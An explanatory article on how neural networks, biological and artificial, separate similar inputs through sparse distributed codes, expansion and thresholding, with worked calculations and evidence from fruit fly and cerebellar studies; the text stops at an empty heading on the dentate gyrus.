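# How Neural Networks Separate Similar Inputs, and What Distributed Codes Mean for Reading Single Units

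## Activity patterns, overlap and kinds of neural code

Neural networks represent an input by activity across many units. A unit is one neuron in a brain or one coordinate of a layer in an artificial network, and the list of all units' activities for one input is its activity pattern. Similar inputs tend to evoke similar patterns, which helps a network apply what it learned from one input to another but causes errors when the two call for different responses. Some circuits therefore perform pattern separation, transforming activity so that two patterns overlap less afterwards. The patterns usually belong to a distributed code, in which many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. This makes it hard to learn what a network represents by examining one unit at a time.

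In 1972 the neurophysiologist Horace Barlow argued that single neurons stand for meaningful features of the world, so a few active neurons together form a description of it. Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, judged that recordings from high-level visual cortex, where cells respond to faces or complex shapes, mostly support Barlow. Connectionists in the 1980s took a different view. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared local representations, which use one unit for each entity, with distributed ones, which represent each entity as a pattern over many units, and defended the second kind for its efficiency and automatic generalisation. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky then worked out how such patterns could hold structure, using products of unit activities to tie a value to its variable. In 1988 Pentti Kanerva, at NASA, described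 a "sparse distributed memory" that stores long binary words across many locations and can recover a word from a partly wrong cue. "Sparse" here describes the storage locations, which are few and scattered among an enormous number of possible addresses, while the words themselves need not be sparse.

### Patterns as vectors

Suppose three units respond to one input with activities x = (3, 1, 0) and to another with y = (1, 3, 0). Each pattern is a vector, an arrow in a space with one axis per unit. The dot product of x and y is the sum of the unit-by-unit products, 3×1 + 1×3 + 0×0 = 6. For binary patterns, where each unit is either on or off, the dot product is the number of active units the two patterns share.

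The dot product grows with overall activity, so doubling every activity in x doubles it. Cosine similarity removes this dependence by dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Both lengths here are √10, which gives 6/10 = 0.6, the cosine of an angle of about 53 degrees. Pearson correlation also measures overlap, using the same calculation after subtracting each pattern's mean (4/3 for both). Here it is much lower, at 1/7, or about 0.14.

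Much of the difference between cosine and correlation comes from units that are silent for both inputs. Adding seven such units to the example leaves the cosine at 0.6 but raises the correlation to 0.52, because the two patterns now match on which units are silent. Madar, Ewell and Jones (2019), in *Temporal pattern separation in hippocampal neurons through multiplexed neural codes*, criticised the literature for often conflating "decorrelation" with "orthogonalisation". They stimulated slices of mouse hippocampus with trains of pulses and recorded single cells, treating the spike counts in successive time bins as the vector, so each axis was a time bin rather than a unit. With 10-millisecond bins, the output trains were closer to orthogonal than the input trains, and vector length contributed little to the separation. With wider bins, the angular separation weakened and differences in length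 grew. The amount of separation found in the same recordings therefore depends on the measure and the time window.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2024) define pattern separation formally in *An Information-Geometric Formulation of Pattern Separation and Evaluation of Existing Indices*. A transformation f separates two patterns x and y if d(x, y) < d(f(x), f(y)), where d is a measure of dissimilarity, so each choice of d defines a different computation. The researchers also simulated a pair of neurons, holding both firing rates fixed and varying only how often the two fired together. Correlation, cosine and a count of mismatched entries did not detect the change, because they compare two patterns entry by entry and miss changes in coordination within a pattern.

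*Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025) uses correlation as its measure because neither population size nor average firing rate affects it. Both differ between the input and output of the simulated circuit, which has 700 input spike trains and 3,600 output cells that fire much more rarely.

### Three things called orthogonal

Two vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. Researchers in this field apply the term to three kinds of object, and orthogonality of one kind does not imply orthogonality of another.

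Two activity patterns are orthogonal when their dot product is zero. If activities cannot be negative, as with firing rates, every term in the dot product is zero or positive, so two patterns are orthogonal only if they share no active unit. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, but their correlation is −0.5, so orthogonal does not mean uncorrelated. Many layers in artificial networks have signed activities, and there orthogonal patterns can share active units. The patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) use exactly the same two units, yet their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0. Orthogonal patterns let a network store items without interference, but as Hinton and colleagues pointed out, they also remove the generalisation that makes distributed codes attractive.

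A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, and its feature direction is the direction in activity space that represents it. This direction may lie along one unit's axis or across several units. The first is more likely when the network has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out the units' axes. Suppose green, square and circle have the orthogonal directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A green square then produces the pattern (1, 1, 0) and a green circle produces (1, 0, 1). These patterns have a cosine of 0.5 because both inputs are green. So even when features are orthogonal, inputs that share a feature produce overlapping patterns, and that overlap is useful. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions can be only nearly orthogonal.

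**Subspaces for two tasks.** During a task, the activity of a large population usually varies along a few directions, which span a subspace. Two subspaces are orthogonal if every direction in one is orthogonal to every direction in the other. Researchers measure how close two subspaces are to orthogonal by the angles between them, or by how much of the activity in one condition the main directions of the other can explain. For example, *Rule-based modulation of a sensorimotor transformation across cortical areas* (2024), a study in mice, took the top three principal components (the directions of greatest variance) from trials on which the animals responded to a touch, and calculated how much variance those components captured on trials where the animals correctly withheld a response.

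Orthogonal subspaces are one way to keep tasks apart. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) described a solution that puts each of two conflicting tasks on its own low-dimensional surface, and found evidence for it in brain data. Networks do not always separate tasks this way. In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026), 20 model networks learned five decision tasks at once. Four of the tasks ended up in largely shared subspaces, while the fifth, which required holding an offer in memory, ended up in a nearly orthogonal subspace. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch among three related tasks and found the same subspaces in use across them. Even perfectly orthogonal subspaces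 can involve the same units. For example, the activity patterns (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) are orthogonal, but both involve the first two units.

### Measuring sparseness

The coding level is the fraction of units active for a given input, and a sparse code is one with a low coding level. In a table with one row per input and one column per unit, each row shows population sparseness, or how few units respond to that input, and each column shows lifetime sparseness, or how few inputs that unit responds to. If each unit is either active or inactive, the average fraction of active entries is the same across rows as across columns, because both averages count the same entries. Individual rows and columns can still look very different. For example, if 100 units all fire for the same one input in a hundred and are otherwise silent, every unit is highly selective, but that input activates the whole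 population.

Electrodes usually reach only a few neurons at a time, so for years neuroscientists inferred population sparseness from lifetime sparseness. Microscopes that record a large, dense population at once now let them measure it directly. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) reports that a natural image drove only about 0.5% of the recorded neurons in monkey visual cortex above half their maximal response, considerably fewer than earlier single-neuron estimates had implied. This figure is specific to natural images and to that threshold. Graham makes the broader point in *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning* that a code is sparse only for some set of inputs.

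Several formulas are in common use, and they reward different things. The simplest is the fraction active. The top-k energy is the share of the summed squared activity that the k most active units hold. Hoyer's measure compares the sum of activities with the vector's length:

Hoyer = (√N − Σr / √Σr²) / (√N − 1)

Here r is a unit's activity and N the number of units. The value is 0 when all units are equally active and 1 when only one is active. A formula due to the neuroscientists William Vinje and Jack Gallant runs from 0 to 1 in the same way:

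S = [1 − (Σr/N)² / (Σr²/N)] / (1 − 1/N)

It applies unchanged to a row of the table or to a column, as in *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* (2024), where it serves for both. Three patterns over four units show how far the measures can part:

| Pattern | Fraction active | Top-1 energy | Hoyer | Vinje–Gallant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
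| (7, 1, 0, 0) | 50% | 98% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| (7, 1, 0.1, 0.1) | 100% | 98% | 0.84 | 0.89 |

Adding a tiny amount of noise to the third pattern raises the fraction of active units from half to all but barely changes the other measures. Counting a unit as active only above some threshold fixes this, but the fraction then depends on the threshold.

Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, is high when most responses are close together and a few are far from the rest. Subtracting 3 makes its value zero for a Gaussian distribution. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, doubted that kurtosis suits real neurons, whose responses cannot go below zero, though later work on primate vision, such as *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (2021), has still used it. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures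 of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six reasonable requirements, and only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, met them all. One requirement is that duplicating every unit should not change the value. Hoyer's measure drops when every unit is duplicated, so using it to compare layers of different widths can mislead.

### What each kind of code can hold, and what a readout can use

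With a local code, in which one unit is active per item, ten binary units can represent 10 items. If exactly two units are active, there are 45 possible patterns; if any number may be active, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. For n units with w active, the number of patterns is "n choose w", which becomes very large as n grows, even when w is a small fraction of n. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, calculated about 2.4 × 10⁸⁴ patterns for 2,048 units with 40 active, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. A dense code, with about half the units active, has far more patterns still, but no animal or machine will encounter enough inputs to need them.

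The number of patterns a code can represent doesn't measure how well it tolerates noise, and very sparse codes tolerate noise poorly. Suppose a detector accepts any pattern that contains at least half of the active units in its target pattern. Ahmad and Hawkins estimate that with 1,024 units and 4 active, the chance that a random pattern triggers the detector is one in 14,587. With 20 active, the chance is below one in 10¹³.

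The other constraint is what the next stage can extract. The simplest way to use a pattern is a linear readout, a weighted sum of unit activities, with a threshold if the answer has to be yes or no. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the trade-off with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes. A local code needs sixteen units to represent them, but a linear readout can then pick out any set of them, including black circles and white triangles without black triangles or white circles.

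A compositional code, with one unit per colour and one per shape, needs only eight units, but a threshold readout can no longer select black circles and white triangles while rejecting black triangles and white circles. The weights for black and circle would have to sum to more than the threshold, as would those for white and triangle, while the sums for black and triangle and for white and circle stayed below it. This is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total. The advantage of the compositional code is that a readout for "green" works immediately on a green shape the network has never encountered.

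A dense code needs only four units, since four bits can distinguish sixteen items. If the bit patterns are assigned to items arbitrarily, a weighted sum of the units generally cannot pick out a colour or a shape. A thresholded weighted sum can produce only 1,882 of the 65,536 ways to divide the sixteen patterns into "yes" and "no".

A successful linear readout is weak evidence about what a network uses. In the local code, a readout can detect "red" by adding up the units for red items, although, as Olah notes, nothing in that code should be called a red feature.

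Sparse distributed codes fall between the extremes. Földiák gives the usual case for them: they have ample capacity, a single layer can learn many more input–output associations, and patterns interfere only if they share units. If two unrelated patterns each activate 200 of 10,000 units at random, each unit active in the first has a 2% chance of being active in the second, so the patterns share about 200 × 0.02 = 4 units. Roughly one pair in sixty shares no units, which makes the two patterns exactly orthogonal, and fewer than one pair in ten million shares 20 or more.

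The cosine of such a pair is about 4/200 = 0.02, the same as the coding level. With 5,000 units active in each pattern the pair would share about 2,500 and the cosine would be 0.5, although the patterns are just as unrelated. The correlation averages zero in both cases. For binary patterns with the same coding level f the two measures are tied together by

correlation = (cosine − f) / (1 − f)

A circuit can therefore lower the cosine between unrelated patterns just by silencing units. Similar inputs start with a cosine well above the chance level for unrelated patterns. For example, two patterns that share 150 of their 200 active units have a cosine of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.74. Silencing units at random in both would remove some of that excess similarity, but only by discarding part of the signal.

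## How expansion and thresholding separate similar patterns

A circuit can silence the units that receive the weakest input, rather than random ones, so that a repeated input leaves the same units active. The classic proposals of this kind are theories of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Marr (1969), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Cortex*, argued that the cerebellum learns motor skills, and that the enormous layer of small granule cells at its input lets its output cells tell similar situations apart. Albus (1971), in *A Theory of Cerebellar Function*, called this step "expansion recoding" and suggested that it improves the output cells' ability to discriminate patterns and speeds up their learning. The ideas the two proposals share are now called Marr–Albus theory.

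The scheme begins with random wiring from a small layer to a much larger one. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha, 2021) turns the fruit fly's odour circuit into a learning algorithm. In this circuit, 50 types of input neuron project to about 2,000 cells, and each cell adds up the activity of about 6 of the 50. An inhibitory neuron receives input from all the cells and inhibits them in return, which silences roughly the 95% with the weakest input and leaves about 100 firing. Learning happens only at the next stage, in the weights from the 2,000 cells to a readout. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) reduces the procedure to a random linear map into many dimensions, followed by a step that keeps only the positions of the k largest values.

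Inhibition has to grow with the overall level of activity to keep the coding level steady. Suppose each output unit sums four inputs and fires when at least three are active. With this fixed threshold, about 3% of the output units fire when 20% of the input units are active, 31% when half are active, and 82% when 80% are active. Inhibition that grows with activity prevents this increase by raising the threshold.

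The output patterns are less alike than the input patterns because each output unit responds to a combination of inputs, and a small change in the input changes many of those combinations. Suppose two input patterns each activate half of the input units and share 90% of their active units, so that their cosine is 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8. Each output unit has four inputs and fires only when all four are active. A unit fires for the first pattern with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. If it does, each of its four inputs has a 90% chance of being active in the second pattern too, so the unit fires again with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The cosine therefore drops from 0.9 to about 0.66, and the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.63.

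### Calculating the output correlation

The same calculation works for any threshold if each unit sums many inputs. Let g₁ and g₂ be the summed inputs that one output unit receives for two patterns. Across a large layer of randomly wired units, g₁ and g₂ are approximately jointly Gaussian with correlation r. A unit fires when its summed input exceeds a threshold, which is set so that a fraction f of the units fire.

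Each output is then 0 or 1, with mean f. Its variance is f − f², or f(1 − f), because squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing. The covariance between the outputs for the two patterns is the probability that a unit fires for both, minus f². Dividing covariance by variance gives

output correlation = (P(both active) − f²) / (f(1 − f))

Only P(both active) is hard to compute, but when f = 0.5 the threshold lies at the mean and geometry gives the answer. Two Gaussian variables with correlation r behave like the projections of a round cloud of points onto two directions separated by an angle of arccos r. Both projections are positive for points inside a wedge of 180° minus that angle. For r = 0.8 the angle is about 37°, so the wedge covers 143° of 360° and P(both active) is 0.398. The output correlation is (0.398 − 0.25) / 0.25, or 0.59.

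For other coding levels Kang and Toyoizumi, in *Distinguishing examples while building concepts in hippocampal and artificial networks*, use a single integral:

P(both active) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(−t² / (1 + cos ψ)) dψ, with ψ running from arccos r to π

Here t is the threshold, in standard deviations above the mean. A coding level of 0.05 needs t = 1.645, and with r = 0.8 the integral gives 0.0248, about ten times the 0.0025 that independent firing would produce. The output correlation is (0.0248 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or 0.47. In a layer of 2,000 units with 100 active for each pattern, the two patterns would share about 50 active units, compared with about 5 for unrelated patterns.

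| Correlation of summed inputs | Output correlation, f = 0.5 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The Gaussian approximation is accurate even for small numbers of inputs. For the units that need all four inputs, it gives 0.63, the same as the exact count. Kang and Toyoizumi also found that it closely matched simulated networks of 1,000 units.

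The threshold lowers the expected correlation, but enlarging the layer does not, because the formula does not include the number of output units. Expansion matters because it makes a low coding level practical. At f = 0.05, a layer of 50 units would have only two or three active at a time, so the number shared by two patterns would depend largely on chance.

For independent random weights, r equals the cosine similarity of the two input patterns, which is higher than their correlation when activities cannot be negative. Kang and Toyoizumi write it as r = a + ρ − aρ, where a is the fraction of input units active and ρ is the correlation of the input patterns. Two patterns with half their units active and a correlation of 0.8 give r = 0.9, so the output correlation at f = 0.05 is 0.62, compared with 0.47 for r = 0.8.

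Weakly related patterns can even become more alike. With half the input units active and ρ = 0.1, r is 0.55 and the output correlation at f = 0.05 is about 0.24. If each unit's weights sum to zero, for instance because inhibition cancels the average excitation, r equals ρ and this increase does not occur. The increase is also small when the input patterns are sparse. Kang and Toyoizumi found that sparse, nearly uncorrelated patterns stay nearly uncorrelated in the next layer, even if that layer is denser.

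### What a linear readout gains from more dimensions

Lower overlap helps only if a later stage can use it. *Learning, fast and slow* (Meister, 2022) gives a geometric example. Suppose an animal has to sort events into good and bad using the activity of two sensory neurons. In the plane defined by their activity, good and bad events may be so mixed that only a complicated boundary separates them. After a random nonlinear projection onto more neurons than there are events, a flat boundary can generally separate all the good events from the bad ones. A linear readout with a threshold implements such a boundary, and a simple learning rule can find it.

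In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how often this works. Take P points in N dimensions, in general position, meaning that no N of them happen to lie on a common plane through the origin. The number of ways to split them into two groups with a plane through the origin is

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

P points can be split into two groups in 2ᴾ ways. For 20 points, a plane can produce about 1% of these splits in 5 dimensions, exactly half in 10, 99% in 15, and all of them in 20. The fraction is always half when P is twice the number of dimensions, N, so a readout can learn arbitrary labels for roughly 2N patterns.

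A threshold adds one dimension to the count because the plane no longer has to pass through the origin. Four units and a threshold would therefore allow 3,882 splits of sixteen points in general position. The dense four-bit code for coloured shapes allows only 1,882, because its sixteen patterns are the corners of a four-dimensional cube and many of them share a plane.

Adding units does not by itself add dimensions. If 100 inputs drive 1,000 units with no threshold, every output pattern still lies in a 100-dimensional subspace, and a linear readout does no better than it would on the inputs themselves. A threshold bends that subspace so that the patterns spread into all 1,000 dimensions, though unevenly. In a lecture on such networks, Sompolinsky showed that the 100 strongest directions of the output still carry more than their share of the variance because the input layer is small.

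The participation ratio measures this unevenness. It starts from the variances λ of the activity along its principal components:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4. If one direction has variance 9 and the other three have variance 1, the value is 144/84, or about 1.7, although the activity still occupies four dimensions.

The participation ratio also depends on how much the outputs overlap. In a layer of M thresholded units it is approximately 1 / (1/M + c²), where c² is the average squared output correlation between pairs of inputs, as predicted by the formula in the previous section. For example, two random patterns of +1s and −1s over 100 input units typically have a chance correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, which the threshold reduces but does not remove. With 1,000 output units, the participation ratio for such patterns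 is about 200 at a coding level of 0.5 and about 650 at 0.05. With 10,000 units it rises only to about 240 and 1,550, and adding more units cannot raise it beyond about 245 and 1,800. Sparse activity therefore adds dimensions, but the size of the input layer limits how many there can be.

Besides helping to sort inputs into two groups, random expansion can help estimate how densely they are distributed around a given point. Sinha and Tosh prove in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* that a linear function of the sparse code can produce this estimate.

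### Noise grows along with the differences

Cover's count treats each input as a single point, but an animal never receives exactly the same signal twice. The readout has to give the same answer for a cloud of slightly different patterns, and random expansion increases the spread within each cloud as well as the distances between clouds.

In the first row of the table above, two patterns have summed inputs that correlate at 0.99, a difference of 0.01 from perfect correlation. After the threshold, the difference is 0.09 at a coding level of f = 0.5, 0.12 at f = 0.05 and 0.15 at f = 0.01. For inputs that correlate at 0.5, the difference grows only from 0.5 to between 0.67 and 0.88. Near-identical inputs move apart fastest because a small change in summed input flips units that were close to their thresholds. At f = 0.5 and r close to 1, the output difference is about (2/π)√(2(1 − r)), which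 rises infinitely steeply from zero as r falls below 1. Lower coding levels amplify small differences more because a larger share of the active units is only just above the threshold in the tail of a Gaussian.

Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, analyzed clustered inputs, where each cluster stands for one stimulus and the spread within it for noise. Random expansion amplified the noise, and sparser codes amplified it more. In an example from Sompolinsky's lecture, noise of 0.2 at the input became about 0.6 after a single random layer, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated (equivalent to one minus the correlation). The formula gives the same result at a coding level between 0.01 and 0.02, where an input correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.4.

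Making the code sparser helps up to a point, because chance similarity between unrelated patterns shrinks faster than the useful similarity within a cluster. A rough measure of the benefit is the correlation between two noisy versions of a stimulus divided by the typical chance correlation between unrelated stimuli. With 100 input units and noise of 0.2, this ratio is 0.8/0.1, or 8, at the input. After expansion to 1,000 units, of which a fraction f are active on average, it is about 8 at f = 0.5, 12 at f = 0.05, 11 at f = 0.01 and 9 at f = 0.002, where only two units are active on average. The ratio is therefore best at an intermediate coding level. Sompolinsky reported a similar pattern for a trained readout, whose error was high for very sparse codes, lowest at an intermediate level, and rose gently as the code became denser.

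Without noise, the readout's error keeps falling as units are added to the layer, but with noisy inputs it levels off above zero. Sompolinsky called this surprising, since he and his colleagues had expected a large enough layer to drive the error to zero. The overlap calculation makes it less surprising, because adding units reduces only the sampling fluctuations in how many active units two patterns share. It doesn't remove the overlap set by the input correlations and the threshold.

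Babadi and Sompolinsky propose replacing random weights with synapses that encode the clusters themselves. A highly sparse expanded layer then reduces both the noise within a cluster and the excess overlap between clusters. This requires some learning before the readout starts to learn, so it loses the main attraction of the Marr–Albus scheme, a first layer that can be fixed in advance for any task.

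Noise also complicates the measurement of separation. In *Robust and consistent measures of pattern separation based on information theory*, Bird, Cuntz and Jedlicka (2024) deleted spikes from artificial spike trains, in one condition at random with probabilities between 50% and 95%. Standard scores, including those based on cosine and correlation, typically improved as more spikes were deleted, even when almost no information about the input remained. Low output overlap can therefore mean either that a circuit separates its inputs or that it destroys them. Bird and colleagues recommend scoring the mutual information between input and output, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Training a readout on the output is a cruder check that also distinguishes the two cases.

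### How sparse the code should be depends on the task

Early analyses mostly tested the scheme on random categories, in which each stimulus gets an arbitrary label and similar stimuli can have different labels. Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, compared this task with learning a smooth function, such as how a limb moves in response to a command. They used the same network for both tasks, a random expansion with a threshold and a trained linear readout, and varied only the coding level.

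For random categories, with 50 input variables, 1,000 stimuli and 10,000 expansion units, the best coding level was below 0.1. It stayed below 0.1 when the number of stimuli, the noise or the number of input variables changed. For smooth functions of three variables, the best level was much higher, and it rose as the function became smoother. A network that predicted the next hand position of a simulated two-joint arm also did best with a much denser code than random categories required.

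When a readout learns the right answer for one input, its answers for other inputs change in proportion to how much their codes overlap with that input's code. In a sparse code, overlap falls quickly as inputs become less alike, so learning mainly changes the answers for close neighbours. This is ideal when neighbours have unrelated labels. It is wasteful when the right answer varies slowly across inputs, because the readout has to learn separately in each small region what it could have carried over from a nearby one.

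Xie and colleagues make this exact by splitting the function to be learned into components that vary slowly or quickly across the inputs, much as a sound can be split into low and high notes. A component of size c adds an error proportional to (c / (C + λ))², where C is the same for all components and λ depends on both the code and the component. Dense codes have relatively large λ for the slow components, and sparse codes increase λ for the fast components relative to the slow ones.

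Higher dimension does not always improve performance. In their model, lowering the coding level kept increasing the dimension of the expanded layer, but performance on smooth tasks got worse. Cover's count of separable groupings includes every labelling a code can produce, even jagged ones that the task will never require. The participation ratio also does not account for which labellings the task requires.

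### Why a few inputs per unit can be enough

Granule cells in the cerebellum receive only about four inputs each, and the corresponding cells in the fly receive about six or seven. More inputs might let a unit respond to richer combinations, but units that share many inputs behave alike.

The cost is easy to calculate for N independent inputs of equal strength and a large layer in which each unit adds up K of them, chosen at random. Before any threshold, the participation ratio of the summed inputs is

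N / (1 + (K − 1)² / (N − 1))

With 100 inputs this gives 100 dimensions for K = 1, 92 for K = 4, 55 for K = 10 and 15 for K = 25. The number falls as K grows because purely excitatory units with many inputs all follow the total activity of the input layer. Although K = 1 gives the highest count, the threshold can add dimensions only if units have two or more inputs. A unit with one input just copies it, and thresholding a copy creates no new combinations. A handful of inputs is enough for plenty of variety, since there are nearly 16 million ways to choose 6 inputs from 50, far more than the fly's 2,000 cells can use.

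Wiring also takes up space. If a circuit has room for 10,000 connections from 100 inputs, it can have 2,500 units with 4 inputs each, or 400 units with 25 each. Xie and colleagues fixed the total at 10,000 connections and found that a small number of inputs per unit worked best for every smooth function they tried, regardless of how smooth it was. Earlier models had given the same result for random categories. The best number of inputs per unit therefore hardly changes with the task, although the best coding level does.

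Simulations of the cerebellar input layer distinguish the effect of shared wiring from that of sparse activity. One model represents a ball of tissue 80 micrometres across, with about 180 input terminals and 480 granule cells. Neighbouring inputs tend to be active together, as they probably are in the animal. A simple classifier learns random categories from either the inputs or the granule cells. It learned up to eight times faster from the granule cells when each had two to five connections, but with 16 connections per cell it could learn more slowly than from the inputs.

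The coding level could not explain this, because sparse and dense wiring made the activity sparser by similar amounts. To test whether correlations between units caused the difference, the modellers shuffled the granule cells' activity until its correlations matched those of the inputs, without changing firing rates or sparseness. Densely wired networks then learned quickly too. Without shuffling, correlations from shared wiring slowed learning up to 20-fold, whereas in networks with few connections the threshold removed correlations already present in the input and sped up learning up to fourfold. A more realistic model with spiking neurons still learned up to four times faster than a classifier working on the raw input, so the gain persisted despite noise, although it was smaller.

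Billings, Piasini and colleagues (2014) found in *Network Structure within the Cerebellar Input Layer Enables Lossless Sparse Encoding* that a layer can make its activity sparser without losing information over the widest range of input levels when each unit has few connections and a threshold that follows network activity.

These results depend on assumptions about the inputs. Xie and colleagues showed that four excitatory connections per cell perform almost as well as full connectivity with random positive and negative weights, provided that each input unit carries a random mixture of the task variables. Sparse wiring did much worse when the input units fell into groups that each carried one variable, because many expansion units then drew on the same few variables. Adding input units did not help. Random sampling is also an idealisation. *Cerebellar computations across the lifespan*, an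 editorial, describes a mouse study that traced connections under the electron microscope and found that individual granule cells prefer particular classes of input fibre.

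## Pattern separation in insect, cerebellar and hippocampal circuits

Evidence that real circuits separate patterns comes mainly from the mushroom body of the fruit fly, the cerebellum, and the dentate gyrus. The dentate gyrus is the input stage of the hippocampus, a structure that mammals need for remembering events. The fly gives the strongest evidence, because researchers switched off a single neuron on each side of its brain and saw both the code and the behaviour change.

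### The fruit fly's mushroom body

The fly's mushroom body contains about 2,000 Kenyon cells, the expansion cells of its odour circuit. They converge on only 34 output neurons, according to *Plasticity-driven individualization of olfactory coding in mushroom body output neurons* (2015). The neurons that feed the Kenyon cells respond broadly, many of them to most odours. But only about 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond to any given odour, and those fire just a few spikes. Each half of the brain has one inhibitory neuron, the anterior paired lateral (APL) neuron, that reaches throughout the mushroom body.

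In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested whether this neuron keeps the code sparse and whether flies need it to. They gave chosen neurons a protein that, above about 30 °C, stops them from signalling to other cells. Blocking the output of all Kenyon cells made the cells respond much more strongly to odours, as expected if they normally drive their own inhibition. Blocking one class of Kenyon cell at a time had little or no effect, so the inhibition seems to depend on the activity of the whole population.

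Blocking the APL neuron also strengthened the Kenyon cells' responses, while activating it almost abolished them. Across seven test odours, blocking either half of the loop made the activity patterns denser and more correlated with one another. Silencing the Kenyon cells did not strengthen the responses of their input neurons, so the change arises inside the mushroom body.

In the behavioural test, the similar odours were two mixtures of the same two chemicals, in ratios of 1:4 and 4:1. The dissimilar pair was the 4:1 mixture and δ-decalactone, a chemical that barely excites the fly's odour receptors. Each fly smelled the 4:1 mixture for a minute while receiving electric shocks, and five minutes later it could move between the two odours in a pair. The genetic method affected neither, one or both of a fly's APL neurons at random, so unaffected flies with the same genetic make-up could serve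 as controls. The researchers tested 694 flies and dissected each one afterwards to determine its group.

At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked avoided the punished odour as well as controls did when the alternative was δ-decalactone, but less well than controls when the alternative was the similar mixture. At 21 °C, where the protein has no effect, the groups did not differ. Flies with one APL neuron blocked showed a slight deficit that was not statistically reliable.

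A general loss of learning would have affected both pairs. Blocking the neuron made the code for the punished mixture denser in both tests, but that code's correlation with the code for δ-decalactone stayed low, and the flies could still tell the two apart. Lin and colleagues concluded that sparseness helps only insofar as it reduces overlap.

The experiment also supports the claim that inhibition has to grow with activity. In normal flies, the mixtures and δ-decalactone produced similarly sparse codes, although the mixtures excite the input neurons far more. Blocking the APL neuron greatly increased the difference in sparseness. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, traced part of this levelling to the region where Kenyon cells receive their input.

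Lin and colleagues accept that blocking the APL neuron might have caused the deficit through some effect other than making the code denser. A decisive test would activate arbitrary sets of Kenyon cells with a chosen amount of overlap, which was not technically possible in 2014. A milder intervention, reducing the APL neuron's production of its inhibitory transmitter, raised the Kenyon cells' activity a little without making the code measurably less sparse, and earlier studies had found that such flies could learn better than normal ones. Extra activity may therefore strengthen a memory, as long as it does not make the codes for different odours overlap.

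### Dense activity in the cerebellum

Granule cells make up more than half the neurons in the human brain. About 100,000 of their axons cross the dendrites of each Purkinje cell, the output cell of the cerebellar cortex, according to *A cerebellar granule cell–climbing fiber computation*. Marr–Albus theory predicts that only a few granule cells are active at once. For decades nobody could test this, because the cells are so small and tightly packed that it is hard to identify which one produced the spikes an electrode records.

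Fluorescent proteins that indicate calcium levels, which rise when a neuron is active, let researchers watch many granule cells at once, and the activity they saw did not look sparse. Ozden, Dombeck and colleagues (2012), in *Widespread State-Dependent Shifts in Cerebellar Activity in Locomoting Mice*, found that granule cell activity rose widely when mice walked on a floating ball. Sylvester, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Population-scale organization of cerebellar granule neuron signaling during a visuomotor behavior*, imaged zebrafish as their eyes followed a moving scene, and a significant fraction of the granule cells responded at any given time. The review *Recent advances in understanding the mechanisms of cerebellar granule cell development* describes imaging by three laboratories in which large populations of granule cells were active while animals received a sensory stimulus, licked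 or pressed a lever. Some of that evidence was still compatible with sparse coding.

Calcium imaging may account for part of the discrepancy. *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells* reports the first recordings from inside individual granule cells in awake mice, which showed very low firing rates when the animals were at rest. The paper also notes that calcium enters a granule cell when the cell receives input, so a cell can appear active in imaging without firing. In addition, the sensors available then could not reliably detect single spikes.

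The animal's state also matters. Low firing rates in a resting mouse are compatible with widespread activity in a walking one, so the cerebellum probably does not have a single coding level. This may be because walking and eye movements are closer to smooth functions, for which Xie and colleagues found denser codes best, than to random categories. If so, a well-adapted circuit should be densely active during movement. But this explanation makes the theory harder to refute unless someone measures the coding level in the same animals on both kinds of task.

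Dense activity would not rule out pattern separation. By the formula for thresholded layers, the correlation between similar patterns falls even when half the cells are active, though by less than in a sparse code. Counting active cells therefore cannot show whether the cerebellum separates patterns. That requires comparing how much the patterns overlap in the granule cells with how much they overlap in the fibres that feed them. Sylvester and colleagues found that granule cells responded in more varied ways than the main groups of neurons that send signals to the cerebellum. This variety among cells makes separation easier, but it does not measure how much the patterns for two stimuli overlap.

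### The dentate gyrus

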